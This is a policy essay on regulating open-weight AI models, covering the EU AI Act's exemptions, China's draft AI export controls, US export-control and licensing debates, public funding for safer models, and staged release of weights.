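The EU AI Act gives open models a partial exemption. Providers of general-purpose models normally have to keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. Article 53 excuses open-source providers from both duties. They still have to adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

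To qualify for the exemption, the provider has to publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify if its restrictions begin at a certain number of users or if some uses need a separate commercial licence. Kimi K3's licence requires hosting companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue to make a separate agreement with Moonshot AI, so the model probably falls outside the exemption. The licence for Amazon's Ergo has a similar clause.

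A model also loses the exemption if it poses a systemic risk, which regulators presume when training took more than 10^25 operations. By the standard formula, a model with 104 billion active parameters, as many as Kimi K3, reaches that line after

10^25 / (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 16 trillion training tokens

The model's provider must then evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and tampering. Some of these duties fit open models badly. A provider can't monitor incidents on other people's computers, and protecting the weights from theft achieves little once anyone can download them.

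The Act applies to foreign providers too if they put a model on the European market, even for free. The Commission can fine a provider or restrict its model, but it can't delete copies that people already have.

### The law in China

China's government supports open models but also wants to control them. On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", as The Wire China (2026) reported. In the same speech, he called for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster compares this with China's rules on generative AI, which emphasize development and security equally, and concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance the two.

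The Chinese government could stop companies from publishing weights, so Webster infers that officials did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Open models have brought China prestige and users, and undercut American companies' prices. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change Beijing's mind, because the state already monitors the platforms dissidents would need to reach people. A hacking threat to China seems more likely to change it.

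FDD (2026), another Washington think tank, described a debate in Beijing in July over export controls on Chinese models. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. The commerce ministry's stated reasons included the use of AI to write malicious code and attack information infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). That concern is close to the trigger Webster had suggested two months earlier.

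China's draft export controls would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or key infrastructure (Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026)). Other technologies would need approval. The draft covers models deployed abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not access through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore sell foreigners API access to a model while keeping its weights in China.

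China's draft controls would exempt technology that developers have already made public through open source or academic papers. The exemption would cover Kimi K3, but it is less clear whether it would cover a new model, whose weights are not public until the developer releases them. It won't help if officials treat that first release as an export. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, but EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that some transfers have needed advance registration since 16 October. Moonshot AI still released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November.

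### Export controls, licences and bans

An export control normally requires a company to get a licence before sending something abroad. Publishing weights online sends them to every country at once, so an export control on open weights is in effect a ban on publishing them without permission. The ENFORCE Act, a 2024 congressional bill that did not become law, could have had this effect. According to CNAS's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024), the bill's supporters cited reports that researchers linked to China's military had used Meta's Llama.

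The best argument for such a control is that a government can lift it later, whereas nobody can reverse a release. It could keep a uniquely dangerous American model from foreign attackers until someone else had an equivalent. The best argument against it, from another article in Just Security, is that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would destroy openness without stopping misuse within the United States.

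Governments can restrict a closed model much more easily than an open one, as the export control on Anthropic in June 2026 shows. The Commerce Department required a licence for any foreigner, even one in the United States, to use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The government lifted the control nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) says this was partly because similar capabilities were available elsewhere. Khawam concludes that export controls can still work, but only if governments apply them at the right points.

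Licensing would let a government examine each model and approve the safe ones, so it would restrict far less than a ban. In the United States, licensing might conflict with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. American courts have sometimes treated computer code that people write and read as speech, but people can't read weights in the same way. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question unsettled but still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

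Those protections could limit how much testing a licensing office does. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly and to justify any refusal in court. A similar deadline for weights would leave time for benchmarks, but probably not for a laboratory trial like Active Site's, in which participants worked for eight weeks.

One advantage of an outright ban over licensing is that it doesn't depend on tests finding the danger. But Just Security argues that a ban on Chinese models is bound to fail because companies already have the weights, and that a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allies. A ban on future releases would avoid the problem of existing copies, but it would sacrifice the research, privacy and competition that open models make possible.

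Few large companies openly support a ban. When US officials were reportedly considering one on Chinese models in July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and over 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions (Lawfare). The letter, which Microsoft (2026) published, presents open models as a way to give Americans more control over the technology they use. Anthropic, accused of wanting a ban, said it had never advocated one and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". All of these companies have money at stake. Nvidia, for example, sells chips that run open models, while Anthropic competes with those models. Anthropic's qualification also leaves open the hard question of which capabilities are dangerous.

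### Encouraging safer open models

Two other proposals aim to produce better open models rather than reduce their number. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* suggests a trade between the US government and leading AI companies. The government would grant the companies the safe harbour from antitrust law that they want, which would legally protect them when they cooperate on security threats such as distillation. In return, the companies would release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

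The proposal's main strength is offering companies something they want in exchange for testing, so it needs no ban. It also addresses a problem for users, who can't plan around American open models because companies release them irregularly. Choosing which models to release is difficult. If they are much weaker than Chinese ones, few people will switch to them, but if they are stronger, they add more risk. A model that passes an evaluation may also become dangerous later, when people find better ways to train and use it. A safe harbour also lets competitors cooperate, which could reduce competition if its terms are too broad.

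Hedlin wants the US government to make safer open models a national priority, which could include public funding. Commercial developers have little reason to pay for safeguards that help people other than their customers. Public money could pay for filtered training data, worst-case tests and research on resisting tampering, and the results would be available to every developer.

If governments funded safer models, the main beneficiaries would be people who are not trying to cause harm. A hospital or a school might choose a safer model because it gives bad advice less often, but a criminal can keep using a less safe one. Funding is therefore a good way to reduce accidents and dependence on foreign developers, but it would do little to stop deliberate misuse. Training a leading model also costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so governments might do more good by spending the money on testing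 and defences.

### What one country can achieve

Raschka's comparison of open and closed models gives a rough idea of how much one country could change. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models and Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. If the US government had blocked Ergo, anyone could still have downloaded the stronger Chinese model, so the best available open model would have been no weaker. If Chinese developers had kept all their models closed and Ergo had been the best one left, open models would have been

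177 − 93 = 84 days

further behind. The calculation assumes that American companies would have released the same models anyway, and it leaves out other countries' models, such as Mistral's Large 4.

American restrictions could make things worse. An article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open models probably wouldn't slow China, and would push governments, universities and start-ups towards Chinese models. Those models tend to have weaker safeguards. In CAISI's tests, one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. But the argument applies only while Chinese developers keep publishing models as good as the American ones. An American open model well ahead of every Chinese one would add a lot of risk, and the US government could prevent that on its own.

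The United States and China could do much more together. They produced 94 of the 96 significant models in the 2025 count that Hedlin cites, so an agreement between them could cover nearly all the leading developers. Neither government has an obvious reason to act first, since whichever did would lose users and influence to the other.

Countries without leading developers can't control what others publish, but they can screen DNA orders, protect their networks and set conditions for companies that host models. They also have to consider what happens if the supply of open models stops. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, warns that if Europe adopts Chinese open models uncritically, it will replace one dependency with another. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) advise governments to find out how people use these models before regulating them, because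 download counts don't show whether a model runs a chatbot or a power station.

### Are developers becoming more closed?

CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (October 2026) treats China's draft controls as a sign that Beijing may be moving away from its long support for open weights. Fedasiuk (2026) had already predicted in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable. Both concern what may happen to Chinese models, and government pressure is different from developers choosing to close their models.

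Developers differ in whether they release their models' weights. The leading American companies were already mostly closed, and the Manhattan Institute notes that they don't open even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. OpenAI's gpt-oss was an exception. But Mistral, Moonshot AI and Amazon all published the weights of very large models between October and early December 2026, which suggests that developers are not generally retreating from open release.

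Openness has become more conditional, though. The licences for Kimi K3 and Ergo restrict large hosting companies, and Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners before everyone else. The licences protect revenue but do little to slow the spread of capabilities, while Z.ai's delay could slow it, at least briefly.

### Staged release

A developer can delay publishing a model's weights while it learns more about the model. It can first offer the model through its own service, where it can monitor use and outsiders can test the model. It can then give defenders early access, and publish the weights only if the tests and the first weeks of use reveal no serious danger. Özcan and colleagues similarly favour release tiers based on risk assessments. Delaying release in this way requires no new law, and the developer loses only some time.

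Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after announcing the model, and the British and American institutes published a joint test of its hacking ability in between, so even a short delay can be useful. But the institutes had no power to stop the release, and a test can affect the decision only if the developer has said in advance what result would make it keep the weights private.

Eleven days is also far too short for most defences, since even a prompt fix to open-source software takes about two months to reach its users. A developer will find it hard to wait that long if a competitor is about to publish a similar model, and waiting protects nobody if the competitor publishes first. Staged release is therefore most valuable for an open model that is clearly ahead of the others, because no other release would cut short the time it gives defenders.
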